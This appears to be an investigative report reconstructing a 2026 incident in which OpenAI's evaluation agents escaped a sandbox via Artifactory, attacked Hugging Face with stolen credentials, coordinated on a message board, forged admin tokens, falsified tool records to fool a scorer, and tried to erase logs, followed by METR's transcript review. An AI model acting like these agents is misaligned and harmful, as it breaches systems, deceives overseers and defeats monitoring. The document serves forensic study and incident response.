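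Some records are missing by design. Datadog Security Labs note that Copilot writes an interaction record only for a signed-in user, so an agent that anyone can use without signing in leaves none. The playbook includes a search for such agents. What the log covers also changes over time. Microsoft's *MC720180* (2024), a notice to administrators, announced that records of Copilot's use in meetings would include a link to the recording from March 2024. An investigator therefore needs to know what the log covered on the day in question. For the period before August 2025, the stored conversation may also help. If Copilot's response summarised the memo, Copilot had almost certainly obtained its contents, whatever the audit record listed.

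### Separating the person's act from the agent's

Copilot and many agents work by **delegated access**, which means they use a person's permissions. According to Microsoft, the software usually receives a token that represents both the signed-in user and the application, and presents it to the service that has the data. If the service records only the user, a memo Priya opened in Word and a memo an agent opened for her produce the same log entry.

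Copilot's log avoids this problem by recording the assistant's reads as Copilot interactions rather than as ordinary file accesses by the user. Korman considers this correct, despite his criticism. But an investigator who searches only for ordinary file accesses will miss everything Copilot read.

For agents more generally, Microsoft has introduced Entra Agent ID, which gives an agent its own identity in Entra, the service that manages a company's accounts and sign-ins. According to Microsoft, an agent acting for a user needs both its own authorisation and the user's consent. The `agentType` field in the logs shows whether an identity belongs to an agent. An agent can also have its own user account. Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes this as suited to agents that people message as they would a colleague.

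In May 2026, Graeber had an agent identity named Agent001 send a suspicious invoice email on behalf of his account, then reconstructed the event from the logs. The mail record contained both identities, but its IP address belonged to Microsoft. He used the record's token and request identifiers to find the matching API record, which contained the sender's true IP address. He also used the token identifier to find the sign-in record, which contained the agent's name and permissions.

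The sign-in took place at 15:26:45 and the email left at 15:27:05, but the sign-in record also has a later timestamp, 15:28:55, in its time-of-generation field. An investigator who sorted the records by that field would place the sign-in after the email that depended on it.

The log contains both identities, but Microsoft provides no explicit marker that the agent was acting for Graeber. He inferred it by performing each type of sign-in and comparing the records. An agent acting for a person appears with `agentType` set to `agenticAppInstance` and `agentSubjectType` set to `notAgentic`. The logs would attribute the email to Agent001 whoever used its credential, a limit Graeber does not discuss. In his test, the request came from PowerShell, a command-line program, and he describes no language model choosing to send the email.

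Microsoft's pages differ on how visible agents are. Microsoft presents `agentType` as the way to find agents in the audit logs, but warns in an FAQ that these logs do not distinguish agents by default. Investigators should therefore check the field and look up any identity that is still unclear. According to the same FAQ, activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data, do not separate agents from other identities, so investigators have to join them to the sign-in logs, as Graeber did. As of late 2026, an older agent may still run as an ordinary application without an agent identity. If several agents share one credential, as many did at OpenAI, the name in the log could refer to any of them.

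None of Graeber's three records contains an instruction, so even a separate agent identity leaves open whether the person had asked for that email.

Some assistants from other companies connect to Microsoft 365 by copying files into their own storage, then use the copy to answer an employee's later questions. Microsoft cannot log those reads because they take place on another company's servers. Microsoft's white paper on such tools lists a clear record of what left, when, for which user and why as a "desired future state". The paper compares the tools with Copilot, so Microsoft has a commercial interest in the comparison, but that doesn't change what it can log.

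## Two companies trace one intrusion: Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

When an agent crosses from one company's systems into another's, neither company has a log of the whole route. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had records of what happened on its machines but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not realise until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that they had broken into Hugging Face.

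### The intrusion in outline

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with its usual safeguards reduced, inside a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The agents could install software packages through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. They exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks, and collected Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. They also took over someone's test application on the cloud service Modal and used it as a base outside OpenAI. From there they uploaded datasets that first made Hugging Face's processing software disclose secrets and later made it run commands. They then used stolen credentials to gain administrator access to several groups of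 servers, and copied private source code and benchmark files. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI counts 41 Hugging Face dataset workers on which agents ran code and four private code repositories that they downloaded.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face had two kinds of record. The first was its own platform logs, from the machines that process datasets, the API, and the container in which the agents ran their commands. The second was some of the agents' logs, which Hugging Face retrieved from the base on Modal while stopping the intrusion. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it mapped the actions in the retrieved logs to shell commands and evaluation submissions, then correlated them with its platform logs.

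The submissions were useful because each early one probably recorded a command. The application on Modal accepted code and tested it, and according to OpenAI's timeline, the agents' first root access there (full administrative control) allowed only one command per submission. If that command sent a request to Hugging Face, a matching entry should appear in the API log moments later, just as run 4417's copy command should have appeared in the hosting service's access log.

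Some of the recovered actions are better supported than others. The agents had root access on the outside base, so they could have altered or deleted its logs. Tampering is much less likely for an action that has a matching entry in Hugging Face's platform logs. However, the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) put 4,914 of the recovered actions, more than a quarter, on 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The container logs can't confirm any of those, and the API logs can confirm only the ones that contacted Hugging Face. The summary also doesn't mention hashes or who handled the retrieved logs, which a forensic examiner would want to know.

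Hugging Face could not read many of the agents' messages at first because the agents had split, compressed and encrypted them. It tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests, since an investigator's request full of attack commands looks much like an attacker's. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. According to noze, a plain search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets, and a search that used the agents' encryption key recovered four times as many. The 25% must therefore be a share of the secrets Hugging Face eventually found, which may be fewer than the agents took. Hugging Face claims to have deciphered most of the agents' coded commands and data.

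An examiner can check this use of a model more easily than most. According to noze, the agents' message format included a sequence number and a checksum computed from the content. Anyone with the key can decode a message again with an ordinary program and see whether the checksum matches. There is no comparable test for a model's explanation of why an agent sent the message.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an interactive replay, reconstructs the intrusion from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. It groups 17,613 actions into about 6,280 clusters. Grouping makes the record short enough to read, but the summary gives no rule for when two actions belong together, so the cluster count should not be read as the number of decisions the agents made or attacks they tried. The action count is more reliable, although it includes only the actions Hugging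 Face could recover.

### From the first notice to the reconstruction

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the company cut off the agents' access. By then the company had a log of more than 17,000 events. The reconstruction of 27 July contained only slightly more events, but Hugging Face had changed many of its conclusions about them.

| Question | Notice of 16 July | Reconstruction of 27 July, with later edits |
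|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible? | an autonomous agent system; model unknown | agents in an OpenAI evaluation |
| How did they get in? | two paths that ran code | one path that disclosed files, then one that ran code |
| When? | over a weekend | 9 to 13 July, with times to the minute |
| What customer data did they reach? | still under assessment | five datasets apparently connected to the evaluation, and records of searches |
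| Did they change published software? | no, verified clean | no, although they had obtained write access |
| How well did detection work? | AI-assisted triage connected the signals | several systems produced signals, but nobody connected them during the attack |

The first row changed because OpenAI came forward on 21 July. Hugging Face could not tell from the logs alone whether the model was commercial or one that anyone could download.

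Elastic, a security-software company, calls the second row a clarification, but for anyone building a timeline it is a correction. According to OpenAI's report, the first path disclosed secrets at 04:38 on 11 July, and the first command ran at 16:07. An investigator who relied on the notice might have dated the loss of credentials from the first command, about eleven and a half hours too late.

The two accounts of detection are compatible if the connection came late. The notice promised that serious signals would in future reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests the weekend had slowed the response.

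The row on published software needs careful wording because the sources appear to conflict. According to noze, Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits (recorded changes to code) or branches (separate lines of work on it). But OpenAI reports that on 13 July agents modified a private repository and opened a draft request to merge code, and that the branch was later gone. Both can be true if Hugging Face's finding covers only what remained or what it released. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) takes the second reading, describing the finding as no unauthorised change that shipped.

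Dubach also followed Hugging Face's edits to the reconstruction up to 21 August. One edit corrected the duration, separating the four and a half days of the whole campaign from about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. OpenAI's times support the shorter figure, since 04:38 on 11 July to 14:14 on 13 July is 2.4 days. On 30 July Hugging Face clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running the evaluation, and that an unknown third party had set up the application on Modal. The same edit weakened its statement about the five datasets. Their names and files suggest a connection to the evaluation's challenges and solutions, but Hugging Face no longer claims that they contained the answers. The noze article still says they contain solutions. Hugging Face made these edits in a public repository, where anyone can compare the versions.

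### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI could have discovered the problem earlier, and its report gives enough dates to work out roughly what each group of responders knew. Agents had been leaving one another notes in Artifactory since 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using Artifactory this way and saw agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't say whom that team told.

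The first security alert came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected a port sweep in the research environment, meaning that something was checking many network ports for services that would respond. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

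The responders had correctly identified the event and its source. OpenAI doesn't give the reason for the advice. One guess is that knowing the source may have made the port sweep look harmless, because port sweeps are unsurprising in a test of hacking ability. But the responders couldn't tell from the source what else the agents had done. The evening before, between 20:15 and 20:37 UTC, agents had obtained an administrator token for Artifactory and used it to create two administrator accounts. A list of recently created accounts would probably have shown both, but OpenAI doesn't mention anyone checking one.

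Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised account, plugins that could run commands, and changed settings. They realised that agents had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online at 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service.

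The leaders responsible for detection and response on 5 and 6 July had not learned what the June responders knew. According to OpenAI, the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to them. They were dealing with a compromised service, and rebuilding it was reasonable. If they had known that agents were passing credentials and methods to one another, they would have had good reason to ask whether agents in the next runs would do the same. Some of those runs used a model that had been in training while the old board existed, and on 8 July that model's agents built a new board.

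On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

The third alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual identity-related calls by accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets store, gained root access to an underlying server and created another administrator account. The alert eventually led OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion, which had ended six days before the alert. OpenAI states that the attacks on its own systems played no part in that intrusion.

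All three alerts fell on a Saturday or Sunday, although OpenAI doesn't name staffing as a cause. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what behaviour to look for, so the comparison favours the new system.

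### How the two investigations met

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders examined files they had preserved from an outside storage account, which belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents had found the account's login details in a public archive and used the account to store data and tools. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to rotate them (replace them and invalidate the old ones). Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them during its own response, and that its investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

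*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in early August. According to Willison, OpenAI realised that the incidents were the same when it learned that the credentials had already been revoked. OpenAI's report adds the hostname and the outside account, which matter more than this anecdote suggests.

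The credentials are the weakest part of the match. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July mentions a broad precautionary rotation as well as the replacement of affected credentials, so a rotated credential was not necessarily stolen. OpenAI's report treats two rotated credentials as stolen without explaining how Hugging Face knew that an attacker had taken them. If they were among the credentials already exposed online, an unrelated intruder could also have found them.

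The outside account has a similar weakness because its login details were also public. The account and the credentials are also not independent evidence, because OpenAI found the credentials in that account. Suppose two unrelated intruders had a 1% chance of using the same account and a 1% chance of having the same credentials. If the two were independent, the chance of sharing both would be one in 10,000. But if anyone with access to the account could also read the credentials stored there, the chance is close to one in 100.

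The hostname is better evidence. It belonged to a server inside OpenAI's research environment, and an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use it. It would point strongly to OpenAI if Hugging Face found it in the intruder's commands, but would mean little in an ordinary download request, because OpenAI was a customer. OpenAI reported only that the hostname appeared in the investigation. Even so, the three matches together make two separate incidents very unlikely, and the dates also fit. OpenAI was right to describe the credentials as making a single incident "possible" and the other two matches as further support.

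The match is also stronger evidence because the two companies had investigated separately until then. Their later accounts are less independent. OpenAI contributed to the reconstruction that Hugging Face published on 27 July, and Hugging Face's summary cites OpenAI for the escape from the sandbox, so their agreement on the escape is not independent confirmation. However, OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and outside researchers read many of the transcripts.

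The match identified the operator, but not the model or the run. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. A week later it said the pre-release model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The August report attributes the main chain of attacks to this prototype and lists several separate actions by agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

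### Comparing the two timelines

Both timelines are published, so a reader can compare their entries for the same events. All times are in UTC. The times in the middle column come from Hugging Face's reconstruction as noze reports it.

| Event | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| first code execution on the outside base | commands running as root at 04:01, 9 July | 08:30, 9 July; first confirmed root access at 11:34 |
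| agents use a stolen key to join Hugging Face's private network | server joined at 21:23, 11 July | key taken at 20:18, 11 July |
| one credential gives administrator access to several groups of servers | 22:43, 11 July | around midnight, 11–12 July |
| the outside base joins the private network | 12 July | 22:59, 12 July |

In the second row, OpenAI reports that the agents took the key 65 minutes before Hugging Face reports that they used a key. This order suggests that neither company's clock was badly wrong, since a serious error in either would probably have put the use before the theft. The third row may describe two stages of one action or two uses of the same credential, and the time in OpenAI's report is too rough to tell which.

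The first row is a real discrepancy. OpenAI calls the 08:30 entry the first code execution in the application on Modal, but Hugging Face reports commands running there as root at 04:01. A time zone error is an unlikely explanation, even though some time zones are offset by a half hour and the gap is within a minute of four and a half hours. Both companies state their times in UTC, and such an error would leave the 11:34 entry unexplained. OpenAI may have counted only actions it could confirm from its own transcripts, or the agents may have reached more than one copy of the application. The easiest way to find out would be to search OpenAI's transcripts for the exact command that Hugging Face recovered. That command contained an unusual marker word, so a match would be hard to mistake.

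OpenAI's account also changed over the summer. Its 21 July statement said that agents moved through the research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. According to the August report, the agent's direct attempt to reach the internet failed, and it got out by exploiting Artifactory. The July statement also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally, but the later dates show that the alert concerned other attacks and that Hugging Face's reply helped make the connection. The August report doesn't mark either change as a correction, although OpenAI dated its additions to the July statement, including one on 28 July that disclosed four accounts on outside services.

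The Black Hat talk, as Willison summarizes it, also differs from the August report on two points that matter for evidence. In Willison's summary, an agent discovered on 8 May that it could write files to Artifactory, but the report's timeline puts the first such file on 20 April. Willison also writes that OpenAI deleted the agents' messages after the July outage, whereas according to the report, OpenAI preserved the old service's storage. Both accounts of the messages may be true if OpenAI removed them from the running service and kept a copy. The copy matters to an investigator because the messages show which agent learned a technique from which other agent.

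Dubach notes that OpenAI also said its next model, Astra, was not involved. According to the August report, the agents that regained administrator access to Artifactory on 19 July ran on a different model from the same family as Astra. This is consistent with the earlier statement, but a reader who knew only that statement might have assumed the model was less closely related to Astra.

### Many runs with one credential

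OpenAI had deliberately given many research workloads the same Artifactory credential, so the credential in Artifactory's log did not show which run had used it. The stored token in the build example had the same problem. OpenAI's report lists insufficient attribution of a model's network activity among the risks that the environment's controls were meant to address, but the shared credential made attribution harder.

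In a hypothetical case, 200 runs hold the same credential, and the log shows that one of them wrote a file called `notes-7` at 09:00:00. Sixty runs were active at the time. Three of their transcripts contain a write command within two seconds of the log entry, and one of those commands names `notes-7`. The examiner can reasonably attribute the file to that run, but because the log provides only the time and the file name, the attribution also depends on complete transcripts and accurate clocks. It would fail if two agents had copied the same command from the message board, which is plausible because OpenAI's agents shared commands and reproduced one another's methods. A separate credential for each run would identify the run directly, as long as no agent passed its credential on.

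These agents did pass credentials on. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On 11 July, Hugging Face's production credentials were on the board 26 minutes after the first disclosure. Any agent that read the board could then use them, and Hugging Face's logs would show the same credential each time. If the requests went through the base on Modal, they would also share a network address. This may be why Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent", while OpenAI describes many agents in separate evaluations. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that read the transcripts, counts about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face.

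Removing the shared credential in early July did not solve the attribution problem. According to Willison, the agents' second message board used part of Artifactory that required no login, so its entries had no identity attached, not even a shared one. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign its tokens. Anyone with that key can make a valid administrator token, so a valid signature no longer showed that OpenAI had issued the token.

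On 19 July, agents running on the other model found that signing key, along with code for forging tokens, where earlier agents had left them in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read. They used both to make their own administrator token. An investigator who attributed the token to whoever had stolen the key would have named the wrong agents and the wrong model.

The work on Hugging Face was similarly divided among agents. One agent found the user tokens, another built the dataset that disclosed secrets, and agents in separate evaluations repeated that method. Another evaluation run read results that had already been copied to a public dataset, without touching a production worker. The intrusion therefore can't be attributed to a single run. An investigator can attribute each step separately, naming the run where the records allow it and otherwise only the model or company. OpenAI's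 report partly does this. It names the prototype as the model behind the first disclosure of secrets, but attributes the first command on Hugging Face's systems only to "an agent".

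## Outside investigators read the agents' transcripts: METR and Redwood Research

The timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face often attribute a step to "an agent" without identifying the run, and they barely explain why so many agents took part. The best evidence on both points was in the transcripts, which OpenAI held. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers read them. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, joined them under contract. Their findings appeared on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It explains how they reached most of their findings and where the method was weak, so readers can judge which findings to trust.

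### The terms

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. In what order did the key actions happen?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
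5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, contribute to their misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. It also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes, along with three questions from METR's earlier plan for such investigations: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

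OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though the investigators could describe the terms in outline. The two sides negotiated wording to mark the cuts, and a statement on the first page says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. OpenAI also allowed only thirty verbatim snippets of reasoning text, while the private version had more than 100. In the published version, curly brackets mark a paraphrase, and angle brackets inside it mark words whose meaning the investigators were unsure of. Any investigative narrative could use this convention to show readers which words are the agent's own, which are a paraphrase and which are a guess.

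### What changed between visits

The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the agents' main message board in Artifactory, with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files once the fragments were reassembled. The other was about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

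They did not have all of this from the start.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, later about 200 more | too little for confident conclusions; the full copy of the board arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | the same 285 or so | approximate times for actions; most of the attack's activity was missing from the set |
| 15–16 August | 1,196, partly overlapping with the first set | which agent wrote which message; how the large group projects developed; that agents had altered some tool records |

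OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This method selected too many attackers for anyone to estimate from the set what share of agents joined. The final search collected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that came from either of the two models involved and contained the message board's address. Anyone with access to the records could repeat that search, and it also finds agents that read the board but did not join the attack.

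With better data, the investigators corrected some basic misunderstandings. They had thought the word PHASEONE, which appears throughout the board, referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. Cotra told the New York Times, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that their view had "changed in big ways" over the six days. A report written after the first visit would have left out the altered records.

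### Testing whether the records were complete

To find out how much they were missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and had an AI model search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The model found the exact action for 93 messages. For six others, it found only the agent or an agent whose script had sent the message, and one message remained unexplained.

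Most of the six fell into known gaps. Some agents posted messages hours after their transcripts ended, probably because the transcripts were cut short. Two messages disappeared from the record in a container reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and wiped the latest part of its transcript but left its messages on the board. Both came from the same agent, which later saw them there and noted that it did not remember sending them. (METR's breakdown of the six adds up to seven, perhaps because it counts one message from a background script twice.)

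METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. A sample of 100 messages leaves both figures somewhat uncertain. If 93 of 100 random messages have a matching action, the true share is probably between 86% and 97%, so "a bit over 90%" is fair. With one message in 100 unexplained, the true share could still be close to 5%, so "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports.

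The check had already shown on the second visit that transcripts were missing. Of 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack, the investigators could trace only three to a transcript in the set they had then. OpenAI found three more with a closer search, repeated the test on about 300 messages, and traced 25%. It then invited the investigators back to work with the larger set. Because OpenAI could reproduce the investigators' figure, it was harder to dismiss than a general complaint about missing data.

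A sample of the board's messages cannot show which agents read the board without writing on it, or what messages agents exchanged elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through Artifactory. METR finds the estimate plausible but did not examine it carefully. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory and could have deleted or changed entries. In the transcripts METR read, agents sometimes tried to do this and never succeeded, but those transcripts end a week before OpenAI made its copy.

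Tracing messages to transcripts also helped the investigators work out which agent had written them. Anyone could post on the board under any name, so the investigators at first doubted that a name always meant the same agent. Once they could trace almost any message, they found that it usually did. On 13 July one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another, and some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically so that others could check that they came from the same key holder. At least 19 agents posted keys and signed 429 messages, well under 1% of the traffic. A valid signature identifies only a key, so an investigator still needs the transcript to learn which run held it. One agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

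### Putting actions in order

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times quickly enough, so the investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They treated these moments as fixed points and spaced the entries between them evenly in time.

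This method can be wrong when steps take unequal amounts of time. Suppose a transcript has fixed points at entry 200 (14:00) and entry 240 (14:10). The method puts entry 220 at 14:05. But if the first step after entry 200 took eight minutes and the other 39 shared the remaining two, entry 220 happened at about 14:09.

To measure such errors, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours, and compared the two. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. This test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster and a hidden one usually has a close neighbour. The investigators therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten that were fixed points were right to within a few seconds, and the estimates for the ten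 between fixed points were right to within a few minutes. Ten estimates are too few to rule out that as many as a quarter of such estimates are worse. METR accepts that some times, especially near the start or end of a run, may be off by hours.

The method is good enough to reconstruct the main sequence of events. METR's approximate times for the first disclosure of Hugging Face's files and the first commands on its servers are both within ten minutes of those in OpenAI's report. This agreement is only partly independent evidence, because METR relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details.

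An error of a few minutes matters more when the question is who did something first. At least three agents seem to have altered a tool record before the agent whose method the others adopted, but METR acknowledges that its times may be wrong. Its times also put one apparent alteration before the message board existed, which METR thinks is probably a mistake. Investigators can sometimes work out the order without clock times, because transcript entries normally appear in the order they happened, and an agent can answer a message only after another agent has posted it.

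### Why 700 agents joined

In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited that way. The agents got round this within four hours by working out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them a universal cheat, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary that shares the report's title.

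They held back from using it because they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags. An investigator who knew how the scorer really worked, but not what the agents believed about it, would see no reason for hundreds of agents to study it.

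METR finds that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that they seemed to be seeking information about the scorer more than answers to their tasks. This revises the public account from July, when The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the goal as stealing test solutions. A model produced the figure of 700 by classifying every transcript. The figure includes agents that only searched the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials, so fewer may have got inside Hugging Face's systems.

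To study motives, the investigators looked at the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, around 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on 11 July. A model read their transcripts and listed every reason it detected.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| a task solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
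| opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| an assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| resetting the target program | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

The ranking of the scorer as the most important reason comes from a second step, in which the model chose one main reason for each agent. The counts of 97 and 89 do not establish this ranking, because they are close and most agents had both reasons. In the second step, the model chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other runs' records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these choices carefully. If 15 of the 60 agents in the scorer group had really wanted solutions, the two groups would be equal. METR also warns that the two reasons were often hard to separate, since an agent might want another run's record to see how that run was scored.

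The agents' earlier work is better evidence. They could already compute their flags, and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so a stolen answer was of little use to them. Before the attack, most of the activity on the board was about making a cheat look genuine. This evidence comes largely from what agents built and posted, and depends less on one model's interpretation of their reasons.

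It describes the agents that followed better than those that led, because the sample contains only agents that joined after others had found a way in. JAN183411, the agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and then coordinated much of the attack, hoped it "could retrieve prior agents' hidden logs for exact task", which sounds more like a search for a solution. So the July account was incomplete but had some basis.

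Some findings about what the agents knew are firmer. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." An agent that writes this before attacking Hugging Face can hardly have thought it had permission. Another agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset. It dropped the idea when 38148c, the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed it as social engineering (deceiving people to gain access). Across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

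The quarter of the sample that joined the attack on an assignment does not fit the OpenClaw study's scale for who started an action, because the user had not asked for the attack and the agents had not thought of it alone. One OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions. The agreed questions did not cover whether this explains their behaviour.

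### Transcripts that contained false records

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain tool records that an agent deliberately falsified, so the command and result shown don't match what the machine did. In one case, a command should have printed REAL and then waited, but the transcript shows it immediately returning SPOOFTEST. All the alterations METR found were small tests like this one and easy to notice. When agents gave a reason for tampering, it was always to fool a scorer they imagined, never people.

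The count of 96 is a minimum, because the model that searched for alterations missed at least one known case, in the transcript of the agent that founded the board. An earlier search for deception had missed the practice altogether. The investigators then looked for subtler falsification and found none. METR argues that if agents had progressed from obvious tests to undetectable ones, some half-successful attempts should have turned up. This argument is reasonable, but it is somewhat weaker once agents share finished tools, because an agent that starts late can use a working tool without making clumsy attempts first.

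These cases weaken the assumption, behind most work with transcripts, that recorded commands actually ran. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, but neither that attestation nor a hash would reveal an entry that was false when it was recorded.

Investigators can still test an entry. According to METR, an agent had to prepare an alteration through actions visible in its transcript, so investigators can look for this preparation and treat the tool records after it as unconfirmed. Records the agent cannot alter are better evidence. If the agent in run 4417 of the build example had falsified its transcript to show a harmless command at 10:03:05, the hosting service's log would still show the token reading the billing repository two seconds later.

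The reasoning text can also expose a false record. A dedicated search found no attempt by the agents to falsify their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. Agents often remarked on a successful test in their reasoning, so a reader can sometimes learn from the reasoning that the result next to it is false. In these transcripts, the reasoning was apparently a more intact record than the list of actions, but this doesn't establish that it was a true account of the agents' motives.

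Some agents also tried to remove older entries by editing log files they could reach on their own machines. These edits did not affect OpenAI's transcripts, which came from a different mechanism. METR saw no successful removal by 13 July, but it cannot rule one out in the following week, when agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems.

### A model as the reader of evidence

A transcript of a million tokens is roughly 700,000 words long and would take a person more than forty hours to read. The investigators had only six days for over a thousand transcripts, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol run twelve searches over the full set for behaviours such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators themselves read many board messages and parts of many transcripts, mostly ones the model had picked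 out. They did not have time to read much of the analysis from some of the searches.

The model made mistakes that the investigators noticed only later. It left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain.

The model's analysis also tended to favour the agents. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it routine diagnostics, but the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second instance review the case, it suggested that the first instance might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk described the analysis to the New York Times as "very credulous", according to The Indian Express.

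The investigators had no protection against a model that misreported on purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR notes that reading about agents colluding might make a model more inclined to collude. The investigators saw no specific sign of lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed it.

These weaknesses affect some findings much more than others. A person can check the model's match between an action and a message by comparing the two texts. The estimated times passed a test against OpenAI's exact times. A false tool record is often detectable because its command and result don't match. The finding that agents only rarely tried to deceive humans is far less secure, because a credulous reader would miss evidence of deception. OpenAI's researchers also had the impression that such attempts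 were rare, but their own search for severe deception was still under way. The ranking of motives has a similar problem, but the direction of the errors is harder to guess.

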